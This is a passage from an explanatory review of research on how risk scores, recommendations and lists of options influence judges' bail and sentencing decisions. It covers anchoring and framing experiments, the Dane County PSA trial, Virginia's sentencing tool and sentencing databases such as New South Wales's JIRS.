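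Guthrie argues that lawyers resist these effects better than their clients do, and that skilled lawyers can deliberately add options to win concessions from the other side. His participants had barely started law school, so his results can't show whether legal training helps. Neither they nor the students in the tenure experiment were judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include contrast effects among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional magistrates, but the term can also mean judging a case differently because of the one before it, so this is not clear evidence about lists of alternatives.

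A list can also make all of its options look worse. Guthrie describes a study of several hundred visitors to a science museum, who would pay an average of $22.60 for a magazine subscription when they considered it alone, but $18.29 when they ranked four magazines first. The researchers suggest that comparing options draws attention to the disadvantages of each, and that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages. This effect might be useful for a judge, because supervised release may look harmless by itself but restrictive next to a promise to appear, so a list could make her less inclined to accept supervised release automatically. Guthrie's own test, with 39 law students and the price of a car, gave a similar result, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.096).

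### Options left off the screen

Removing options can influence a decision as much as adding them. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* discusses an experiment by Vidmar in which simulated jurors decided a shooting case with ambiguous evidence. The paper concludes that when jurors can consider a guilty verdict with a mild or moderate penalty, fewer choose the extremes of acquittal or first-degree murder.

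A two-sided display for Hale could have the opposite effect. If the designer chooses to present arguments only for a promise to appear and for detention, the screen omits the two orders in between. Some judges who would have ordered supervised release might then let Hale go on his promise, and others might detain him. The county's detention rate could stay about the same while each defendant's outcome depended more on which judge heard the case.

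The comparison with jurors is imperfect because a juror has to choose from the verdicts the court offers, whereas Hale's judge knows that supervised release exists and can order it even if the screen leaves it out. The omission would affect her mainly if she was hurrying or had come to rely on the display.

### Numbers as anchors

The anchoring effect is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just considered. It applies most directly when a judge has to choose a number herself, such as a bail amount.

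There is good evidence that a dollar figure judges have just considered can influence how much they award. Bordalo and colleagues describe an experiment by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich in which federal magistrate judges read about a man left in a wheelchair after the brakes failed on a delivery truck. Some judges only decided how much to award him. Others first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the federal court minimum for that kind of case. The motion was hopeless, and only 2.3% of the judges granted it. But those who had considered it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million in the other group.

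*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Seeing a number moved people's decisions towards it by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, compared with seeing no number. In studies that instead compared groups shown different numbers, the average effect was 0.91. There were some signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. There was also preliminary evidence that the effect depends on legal expertise and on how relevant the number is to the case.

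The same article describes sentencing experiments by Englich and colleagues, whose participants included professional judges. Prison terms moved towards the number a prosecutor demanded, but also towards numbers suggested by a journalist or a computing student. Participants followed the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random.

Researchers disagree about how anchoring works. Suppose the screen shows a suggested bail of $5,000 for Hale, and his judge would otherwise have thought of $1,000. One theory is that she starts by asking whether $5,000 could be right, which brings to mind the facts that support it, such as the missed court date. Those facts still influence her after she rejects the number. Another theory is that her opinion of Hale stays the same, but $5,000 changes what counts as a moderate amount. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, the evidence does not clearly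 favor either theory.

The best design for the screen depends on which theory is right. If the first is right, hypothesis-driven support might help, because it would also show her the evidence against $5,000. If the second is right, that evidence would help little, and she might benefit more from seeing what the court usually orders. In some experiments on damages, people awarded more when plaintiffs demanded more, but did not think the injury was any worse, which fits the second theory better.

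Showing a judge several bail amounts, such as $500, $2,000 and $10,000, may still steer the decision. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), 475 German law students decided a criminal case after seeing recommendations from the prosecution and the defense. Both recommendations influenced the decisions, but the data best fitted an explanation in which each one influenced different students. If judges reacted to bail amounts in the same way, Hale's bail would depend on which number his judge happened to follow, even though the high and low numbers would cancel out in the county's average.

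The confidence score is probably less of a concern. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results from many fields, finds a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, for numbers that people happen to see. The 62% beside "supervised release" is likely to be such a number when the judge is setting a dollar amount. The 27% risk of missing court is different because the judge also has to estimate that risk herself.

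Moving towards a number can also be reasonable. If $5,000 is based on thousands of similar cases, it contains information the judge lacks. The sentencing experiments are worrying because people moved towards numbers that contained no information.

### The same risk in different words

Hale's screen could describe his risk of missing court in several ways:

- a 27% risk that he will miss court
- a 73% chance that he will appear
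- 27 out of 100 similar defendants miss court
- a score of 4 out of 6

The first three wordings are mathematically equivalent, but a judge who sees only a score of 4 for one defendant and 5 for another can't tell how much their risks differ. Calaveras County's document uses the second wording, the chance of appearing, which emphasizes the good outcome.

Experiments on legal decisions suggest that this kind of emphasis could matter. Bordalo and colleagues describe a study by Rachlinski in which law students advised one side in a lawsuit. The two sides could settle for $200,000 or go to trial, with a 50% chance that the defendant would have to pay $400,000. Of the students advising the plaintiff, 77% recommended settling, compared with only 31% of those advising the defendant. Students tended to avoid the gamble when their side stood to gain money and accept it when their side stood to lose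 money.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found a similar shift in the experiment with magistrate judges. But a plaintiff and a defendant are in different positions, so the comparison involves more than wording. In a result closer to the question, they found that judges were more likely to approve a risky plan for reorganizing a bankrupt company when the creditors' payoffs were described as losses instead of gains.

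By analogy, a judge who reads that Hale has a 27% risk of missing court might be more inclined to act than one who reads that he has a 73% chance of appearing. The experiments don't establish this, because they changed how people saw payoffs, not the wording of a probability. They also don't show whether "27 out of 100" would affect a judge differently from "27%". A county could reduce any such effect by printing both outcomes together, as in "Of 100 similar defendants, 27 miss court and 73 appear."

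### Advice before or after the judge's own view

A screen with the same options, numbers and wording could appear before or after the judge has formed a view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested both timings with 150 lay people in Spain. Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. An imaginary AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

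One group saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or change it, then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment first. The table shows how many people were right about the case the AI got wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

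The first row shows that people who judged first did better before receiving any advice, so it isn't evidence that judging first protects people from bad advice. Once they saw the wrong rating, many abandoned a correct answer, and their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating or chose the same level themselves, and 58 chose the right one. The only levels were high, medium and low, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Some of them might have done so anyway, but the wrong advice apparently led many people to compromise between the AI's rating and the evidence. The equivalent in a bail court would be a judge who planned to release Hale on his promise, saw a recommendation to detain him and settled on cash bail. The record would show that she had overridden the software,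 although it had changed her decision.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases and clearer evidence, had similar results. When the witness statements pointed to innocence, participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who had already seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 for those who judged first and 70.8 for the others. But when participants confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

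Seeing the AI's ratings first can also help when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the ratings first judged both such cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The larger experiment found no significant difference, so this benefit may not be reliable.

### Three possible remedies

Asking judges to commit to a view before they see the display is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, a task close to a bail decision. People who made their own estimate before seeing the software's were more accurate than those who saw the software's first or never saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had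 already made a prediction changed it in only 7% of cases after seeing the software's. But in Agudo and colleagues' own experiments, committing first did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong advice.

Agudo and colleagues therefore go further and recommend that the human decide, the AI offer a second opinion to catch possible errors, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. In a busy bail court, bringing in a second judge for every disagreement would be expensive, so the county might have to do so only when either the first judge or the AI favored detention.

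Recording the judge's first decision before the display appears would be useful even if it didn't protect her. The record would come close to showing what she would have done without the tool, which an ordinary court file can't show. It would also reveal compromises like the one in Hale's case, which a count of overrides would miss.

Another proposal is to randomize the order of the options, so that none benefits from always being at the top. This may solve only a small problem, since in *Combined anchoring* it made no difference whether students saw the prosecution's or the defense's recommendation first. It would not reduce the compromise and contrast effects, which depend on which options are present. Cash bail is harsher than supervised release and milder than detention wherever it appears on the screen. Randomizing would, however, let a county measure whether position matters by comparing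 the decisions of judges who saw the options in different orders.

The law could also require the list to show every judge every lawful order in every case. This would stop a vendor from adding a harsh fifth option or leaving out supervised release, and the list would not change with the designer's chosen error rate. It would also rule out prediction sets, whose purpose is to shorten the list.

A list fixed by law can still steer judges. Vidmar's simulated jurors were influenced by which verdicts were available, and Bystranowski and colleagues cite several studies in which legal limits on damages acted as anchors. If a statute lists five orders with cash bail in the middle, the compromise effect could favor cash bail in every court in the state. At least the legislature would have chosen the list in public and could change it.

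The evidence from judges is stronger for the problems than for the remedies. Magistrate judges showed anchoring and reacted to gains and losses, and professional judges took part in the sentencing experiments. But the students in *Combined anchoring* had not yet practiced law, and Agudo and colleagues tested commitment on lay people. They justify this choice by citing earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. That makes similar results from judges more likely, but a court could check by asking its own judges to decide invented cases, half of them before seeing the display and half after.

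## How have judges responded to risk scores and recommendations in real cases?

Court records show what judges do in real cases, where a mistake could put someone in jail or lead to a new crime. Most of this evidence concerns risk scores used at bail hearings, such as the PSA, and a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a PSA printout listing the scores, the violence flag, the defendant's age and criminal history, and one overall recommendation. Researchers sorted these recommendations into two categories, cash bail and "signature bond", the local name for release on a promise to appear. Virginia's tool scores an offender's risk of reoffending and recommends an alternative to prison, such as probation, when the score is below a cutoff.

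These tools are simpler than the term "AI" may suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and that the PSA's weights seem to be rounded coefficients from a standard regression.

### A randomized trial in one court

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the Dane County study, which they believe is the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. A court clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the printout only in even-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew the numbers in advance, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

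Court staff calculated the PSA in every case, so the researchers knew what the tool recommended even when the judge did not. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defense lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the total. The counts used for this table come from a preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

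| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's order matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a promise to appear | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

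The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see them. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the effect was small but probably real.

The judge ordered cash bail more often when the printout recommended it and less often when the printout recommended a promise to appear. These changes almost canceled out in the last row, so a county that tracked only its overall use of cash bail would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

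The notation from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* helps turn the first row into an estimate of how often the recommendation changed the judge's order. Call *J* the probability that a judge follows the tool in a case where she would otherwise have decided differently. Then

agreement when shown = agreement when hidden + (1 − agreement when hidden) × *J*

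75.5% = 69.9% + 30.1% × *J*

which makes *J* about 19%. The Dane County judge apparently gave way to the tool in about one in five disagreements and kept to the original decision in the other four. Given the trial's margin of error, *J* could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%. The calculation also assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge away from it.

Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men who had high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

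### Counting errors that nobody can see

The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of error to assess whether judges' orders improve, not just whether they change. In one, the judge releases someone on a promise to appear and the person is then involved in a new crime. In the other, the judge orders cash bail for someone who would not have been involved in a new crime if released on a promise to appear.

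Courts can count the first kind of error but not the second, needless cash bail, because nobody knows what a defendant with cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment gets around this. Because chance decided which cases came with a printout, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a promise to appear should be about the same in both groups. Each of those defendants received either a promise to appear or needless cash bail. If the share of all defendants who get a promise and stay out of trouble is one percentage point higher in the group with printouts, the share who get needless cash bail must be about one point lower.

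Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data.

| Defendants released on a promise to appear | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| New criminal activity | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |
| No new criminal activity | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |

Releases followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points when the judge saw the recommendation. Releases without a new crime rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. Together, errors fell by a little under two points. In symbols,

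change in errors = change in P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0) − change in P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0)

where *D* = 0 means a promise to appear and *Y* = 1 means a new crime. The method gives the difference between the two groups, but not the total number of errors in either.

A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a version of the calculation that adjusts for defendants' characteristics and found no significant change in either kind of error. The result was the same for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

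The recommendation may still have moderately reduced or increased errors, though the trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the counts above gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points in each direction.

The definition of an error also covers less than a judge has to consider. Suppose Marcus Hale would be arrested for shoplifting whether or not he had to pay bail. The method counts cash bail as the correct order for him, even though it would not prevent the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Avoiding it would require stronger assumptions about what each defendant would do under both orders.

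### Would the tool have done better alone?

In Dane County, the tool never decided a defendant's case on its own. The researchers could still estimate how well it would have done alone, because the judge's decisions often differed from its recommendations.

In the group where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge chose a promise to appear in 195 cases where the tool favored cash bail. The court knows how those defendants behaved, and those who stayed out of trouble would have faced needless cash bail if the tool had decided. In another 89 cases, the judge ordered cash bail and the tool favored a promise to appear. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released on a promise to appear, so the researchers calculated a best case and a worst case for the tool.

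In the best case for the tool, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, and the judge made 89 errors that the tool would have avoided. Even then, if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the tool would have ordered more needless cash bail than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used both groups to narrow the range, and found that the tool alone would have been needlessly harsh more often than the judge. It would not have been significantly better or worse than the judge at avoiding the release of people who then committed a new crime.

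Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how much needless bail matters. The evidence clearly favored the judge over the tool when the researchers treated one needless bail order as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. When they counted the two errors equally, the evidence across all defendants didn't clearly favor either. The tool was never clearly better, even when the researchers gave needless bail very little weight.

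They also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to choose between bail and release using the same information as the PSA. It too would have ordered more needless cash bail than the judge did. The model didn't see the police statements or lawyers' arguments, so this is weak evidence about what a newer model with the whole file could do.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues found the opposite for a different algorithm, a machine learning model trained on bail records. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations where every judge followed the model, it could have cut either crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge was free to ignore the tool.

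Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the PSA would be worth showing. They found that the judge should see it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. The best rule of this type reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Shorter sentences for some people in Virginia

Virginia's risk assessment tool was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but with no detectable reduction in imprisonment or improvement in public safety.

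An earlier version of the paper helps explain how both could be true. In it, Stevenson and Doleac report that offenders with low scores received shorter sentences and those with high scores received longer ones. As in Dane County, the tool moved decisions in both directions, and the total stayed about the same. They also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a second study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The AI tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Offenders with such a recommendation served jail terms almost a month shorter on average.

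The two studies don't necessarily conflict about imprisonment. Ho's figures are for people the tool recommended for an alternative, and Stevenson and Doleac also found shorter sentences for people with low scores. Longer sentences for others could have offset the reduction.

They disagree more seriously about reoffending. Ho found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration and the judge agreed, but 25.71% did when the judge chose incarceration instead. He concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

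The comparison doesn't establish that, because judges chose whom to incarcerate. If they often knew of risks that the tool missed, the people they incarcerated would reoffend more than the others, even if jail had no effect on reoffending. Ho's figures would then be evidence of the judges' skill. Jail might also make people more likely to reoffend, which would support his conclusion. We can't tell from the two rates alone which explanation is right.

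In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, by contrast, following every recommendation for an alternative to prison would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The simulation has a similar weakness, since it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as people outside with the same scores. If judges imprisoned the riskier people among those with the same score, the true increase would have been larger.

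Both studies found racial differences in how judges departed from the tool. Ho found that judges sentenced Black and white offenders about equally harshly on the basis of their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative, judges refused it more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. The recommendations did reduce the difference between men's and women's sentences.

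Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Stevenson and Doleac's finding that an offender's age, marital status and employment also predicted departures from the tool, usually towards leniency. A judge might reasonably care about some of these. For example, prison may harm a parent with a steady job more than it harms someone else with the same risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac interpret these patterns as a sign that judges had aims other than the one the tool served. A departure from the tool may therefore reflect bias, a better prediction or a different view of what a sentence is for.

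### Which judges override well?

The Dane County trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how much judges differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges in a US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their records begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study included 62 judges.

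The researchers relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge detains a defendant like Hale against the tool's advice, the researchers can't observe whether he would have missed court. But a more lenient judge receives similar cases and releases more of the defendants, and their behavior helps the researchers estimate what detained defendants would have done.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. For example, if a judge overrides at random and detains ten of the 100 people whom the tool would release, those ten are no more likely to miss court than the other 90.

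The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, for example, that the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. However, the better group was only about six judges (10% of 62), too few to support firm conclusions about what makes someone good at overriding.

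This seems to conflict with the Dane County results, where the judge's decisions compared well with the tool's. The difference may partly be because the Dane County judge was unusually good. The tools may also have differed in quality, and the PSA's recommendations in Dane County were harsh. It recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, while the judge ordered it in 25%. A judge can easily improve on a tool that is too strict by being more lenient with everyone, without being especially good at judging which defendants are riskier.

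### Do judges rely on these tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on the tools. They point out that the tools have had modest effects and judges often override them. They also argue that the declining influence of the scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias, although they want more studies that follow judges over time.

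Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that judges do not follow these tools blindly, but frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance in the cases where judges agree. They write that judges in the trial's treatment group followed the PSA 70% of the time, but the counts show 75.5%. The 70% figure comes from cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, so that agreement could not have been deference.

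Only comparing the groups can reveal the tool's influence, and even that doesn't show whether the influence was harmful. Suppose the recommendation changes the judge's order in 56 of 1,000 cases, correcting 28 errors and causing 28 new ones. A trial could then find no change in the error rate even though the judge followed bad advice 28 times and this over-reliance harmed some defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for something close to this by separating cases where the PSA recommended cash bail from cases where it did not. They again found no clear improvement, and concluded that the judge did not necessarily override the PSA when it was wrong.

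The evidence that the tools have only modest effects is also mixed. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. If a court would otherwise incarcerate 40% of defendants, that ratio would reduce the figure to about 30%, which is not a small change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller. Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if a decision proved mistaken.

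#### Would a judge who always saw the tool follow it more?

In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA in only half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that this may have weakened its influence. A judge who wants to treat similar defendants consistently might ignore a printout that is missing from half of her cases, but might start to use it if it came with every case.

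In the paper's simplest version of this idea, the judge's chance of following a recommendation she disagrees with is

*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases with a recommendation)

where *b* is her starting level and *a* is how strongly exposure affects her. For example, let *b* be 10% and *a* be 20%. In a trial that shows the tool half the time, *J* is 20%. In a county that always shows it, *J* is 30%. If she would disagree with the tool in 30% of cases, it changes 6% of her orders during the trial but 9% once the county adopts it for every case.

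Imai and colleagues checked whether the printout in one case affected decisions in later cases and found no significant evidence that it did. But their test shuffled the order of the cases, and in every ordering the judge received the printout in half of them. The test therefore could not have detected whether the judge paid the tool little attention because it appeared only half the time. A trial could test this by giving some judges the tool in every case and others in none.

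Exposure could also make judges respond less to the tool. In the same paper, this can happen as they see more high-risk warnings, because a court can act on only so many, or as they notice more mistakes. In the first case, a trial like Dane County's would overstate the tool's influence. The decline in Virginia fits a loss of interest better than growing dependence, but it doesn't show whether judges had learned to ignore bad scores or had stopped paying attention to good ones.

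The paper supports its argument with simulations based on the Dane County data. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the tool altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond to this exposure, so the figures show how much such behavior could distort a trial, not whether real judges behave this way.

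#### What happens when the advice is known to be wrong?

The most direct test of over-reliance is to study cases where the advice was wrong for a known reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such a case outside the courts. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault made some scores wrong, usually by a small amount.

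The hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records. A judge can also compare a risk score with the case file, but only if she has time to read the file.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of judges in Maryland, where people had made mistakes when filling in sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow those that were too lenient. This is evidence of over-reliance by real judges, although the mistakes were made by people, not an algorithm. It also suggests that judges may respond differently to harsh and lenient errors, which an average could hide.

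These studies suggest that judges don't simply sign whatever the tool recommends. They don't show that judges avoid over-relying on it, because most of the bail and sentencing studies have no way to identify which of the recommendations judges followed were wrong. None of them measures automation bias, which would require knowing whether the judge checked the evidence.

### What the record can tell us about alternatives

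All of these tools gave judges a score, a single recommendation or both. The Dane County trial and Albright's study compared cases with and without a recommendation, but none of the studies compared one recommendation with several options, or a recommendation with and without a confidence score. The PSA printout contained more than one score, but the scores were for different risks, not for different orders the judge could make.

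In the trial, which took place in one court, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by about six cases in 100. If a list of alternatives had removed that influence completely, the judge would have decided roughly six more cases in 100 against the tool. Some of those decisions would have been better and some worse. The number could be higher in a court where judges always see the tool or have less time for each case.

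Angelova and colleagues' results suggest a risk in showing judges alternatives. If most judges override the algorithm no better than at random, a display that encourages more overrides will lead to more mistakes, unless it also helps judges recognize when to override. A ranked list might not help with that, because the better judges seemed to rely on information the algorithm didn't have. Hypothesis-driven support might help more if it could draw on the whole case file, but nobody has tested it with these judges.

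Judges may also ignore much of the information in a richer display. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on bail in which judges said they considered many factors, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. If Hale's judge decides similarly, she may pick one number from a screen of four options and four percentages and disregard the rest.

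Finally, judges may respond differently to tools that answer legal questions than they do to risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer already exists, and distrust of algorithms in forecasting, where some errors are unavoidable. Judges know that nobody can be sure whether Hale will come to court, which may make them more willing to override a risk score. They might trust software more when it tells them how much notice a statute requires.

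## Have courts used tools that show a range of outcomes?

Courts in several countries have given judges software that shows a range of outcomes, usually taken from past cases. A sentencing information system is a database that shows what sentences other judges imposed on similar offenders. It's the closest equivalent in actual courts to the lists that researchers have tested on volunteers, though it doesn't recommend a sentence or give a confidence score.

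The Australian state of New South Wales has a tool that shows a range of outcomes, called the Judicial Information Research System (JIRS). Preston and Donnelly, in *The establishment of an environmental crime sentencing database in New South Wales*, describe a screen with graphs of past sentences and a range of features of the offense and the offender. Users can open the judges' remarks in the cases behind each graph. Biscoe, in *JIRS for dummies*, calls this link to the cases "a most useful function".

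### What a graph of past sentences tells a judge

Suppose Marcus Hale has now been convicted of the shop break-in, and his judge looks up similar cases. The table shows invented results for three searches.

| What the judge enters | Past cases | Sent to prison |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a closed shop | 400 | 180 (45%) |
| The same, with one earlier conviction | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| The same, under 30 and employed | 12 | 2 (17%) |

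All three percentages are correctly calculated, but they could give the judge quite different impressions. The cases in the last search are the most similar to Hale's, but there are too few of them to be reliable. A judge who already leaned towards prison could stop at the first search without noticing that she had chosen the figure that suited her.

The numbers at least have a clear meaning, because they show what judges in that court did. That is also the easiest meaning of "80% confident" to check. The remarks give reasons, which a percentage can't, so Hale's judge can read why two of the 12 went to prison and decide whether those reasons apply to Hale.

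The statutory purpose of JIRS, which Biscoe quotes, is "assisting courts to achieve consistency in imposing sentences". It was not designed to make judges more independent of one another. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Research and sentencing* describes consistency as a uniform approach in which courts treat like cases alike, and adds that the program does not interfere with judicial independence.

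Those two aims can conflict. In the earlier sentencing example, five judges would impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. If a graph moves each of them halfway towards the average, they impose 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 years, which halves the spread. If six years is the right sentence, their average error falls from 2.4 years to 1.2. But if two years is right, their average error stays at four years. In both cases the graph makes the judges more consistent, and each judge's sentence depends more on what the others do.

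Past sentences also become a poor guide when the law changes. In September 2018, New South Wales abolished good behavior bonds, community service orders and one type of suspended sentence, and replaced them with two new orders. No database could have shown a reliable range for the new orders until enough judges had used them. LSJ's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System* reports that the statistics now cover these orders.

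### Scotland and Ireland

In 1996, The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system* reported that Scottish High Court judges had welcomed the development of such a system, according to a feasibility study by Strathclyde University's law school. An impact case study published by the REF, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research, lists grants of £125,000 for a first phase in 1996–97 and £210,000 for a second in 2000–02. Hutton (2013), in *From intuition to database*, follows the system from research project to final implementation in the court, and uses its history to argue against theories that exaggerate how far information technology dehumanizes decisions.

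Installing a system doesn't guarantee that judges will keep using it. The subtitle of *Resolute ambivalence* (2000), "Why judiciaries do not institutionalise their judicial decision support systems", suggests that a lack of lasting commitment was already a familiar problem. It is hard to find good figures on how often judges in Scotland or New South Wales consult these systems. Even a high count would be hard to interpret, because a judge might open the graph before she has a sentence in mind or only afterwards, to check that her sentence isn't unusual.

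Building a database like Ireland's can take a lot of work. According to the REF case study, a judge would enter relevant criteria and see the range of penalties that courts had imposed. IPRT's *First interim report on assessing methodological approaches to sentencing data analysis* describes how researchers collected the data by sitting in court, mainly the Circuit Court in Dublin, and recording each case on a standard form. They tried to do the same in the District Court but found it impractical. The database was open to the public, but nobody actively maintains it now.

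A prediction set would need similar upkeep, or its stated coverage would gradually stop being true.

### Options side by side, and systems that draft one answer

Two American tools compared the sentences a judge could choose. Missouri's sentencing commission provided reports that listed a recommended sentence alongside a more lenient one and a harsher one, and in 2010 it began including how much different sentences would cost the state. In Multnomah County, Oregon, Judge Michael Marcus promoted a tool that showed how often similar offenders had reoffended after different sentences.

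Both tools attached a number to each option that described its consequences rather than the tool's confidence. This may be more useful to a judge than a percentage for how likely an order is to be "correct". The cost figures are easier to check than the reoffending figures, which have the same problem as Ho's comparison in Virginia, because judges chose who received which sentence. A judge who sees the reoffending figures side by side may assume that the sentences caused the difference.

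In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced an AI tool that recommends a sentence, which the judge can reject. It is therefore closer to the risk tools used in the United States than to JIRS.

Courts in China and Brazil use AI more widely, mostly to find material and produce drafts. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares the two countries with the United States. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil and helped write its rules on generative AI in the courts. In China, the Same Type Case Reference system finds and analyzes similar cases and drafts judgments. Some regions also offer "robojudges", predictive bots and mediation that people can use without help from court staff. Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems to cope with what Ferrari and colleagues describe as the world's highest rate of litigation.

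A search for similar cases could show a judge a range of outcomes, since similar cases often end differently, but a draft judgment can have only one. If the same software finds the cases and writes the draft, a judge in a hurry may read only the draft and not see that the earlier cases had different outcomes.

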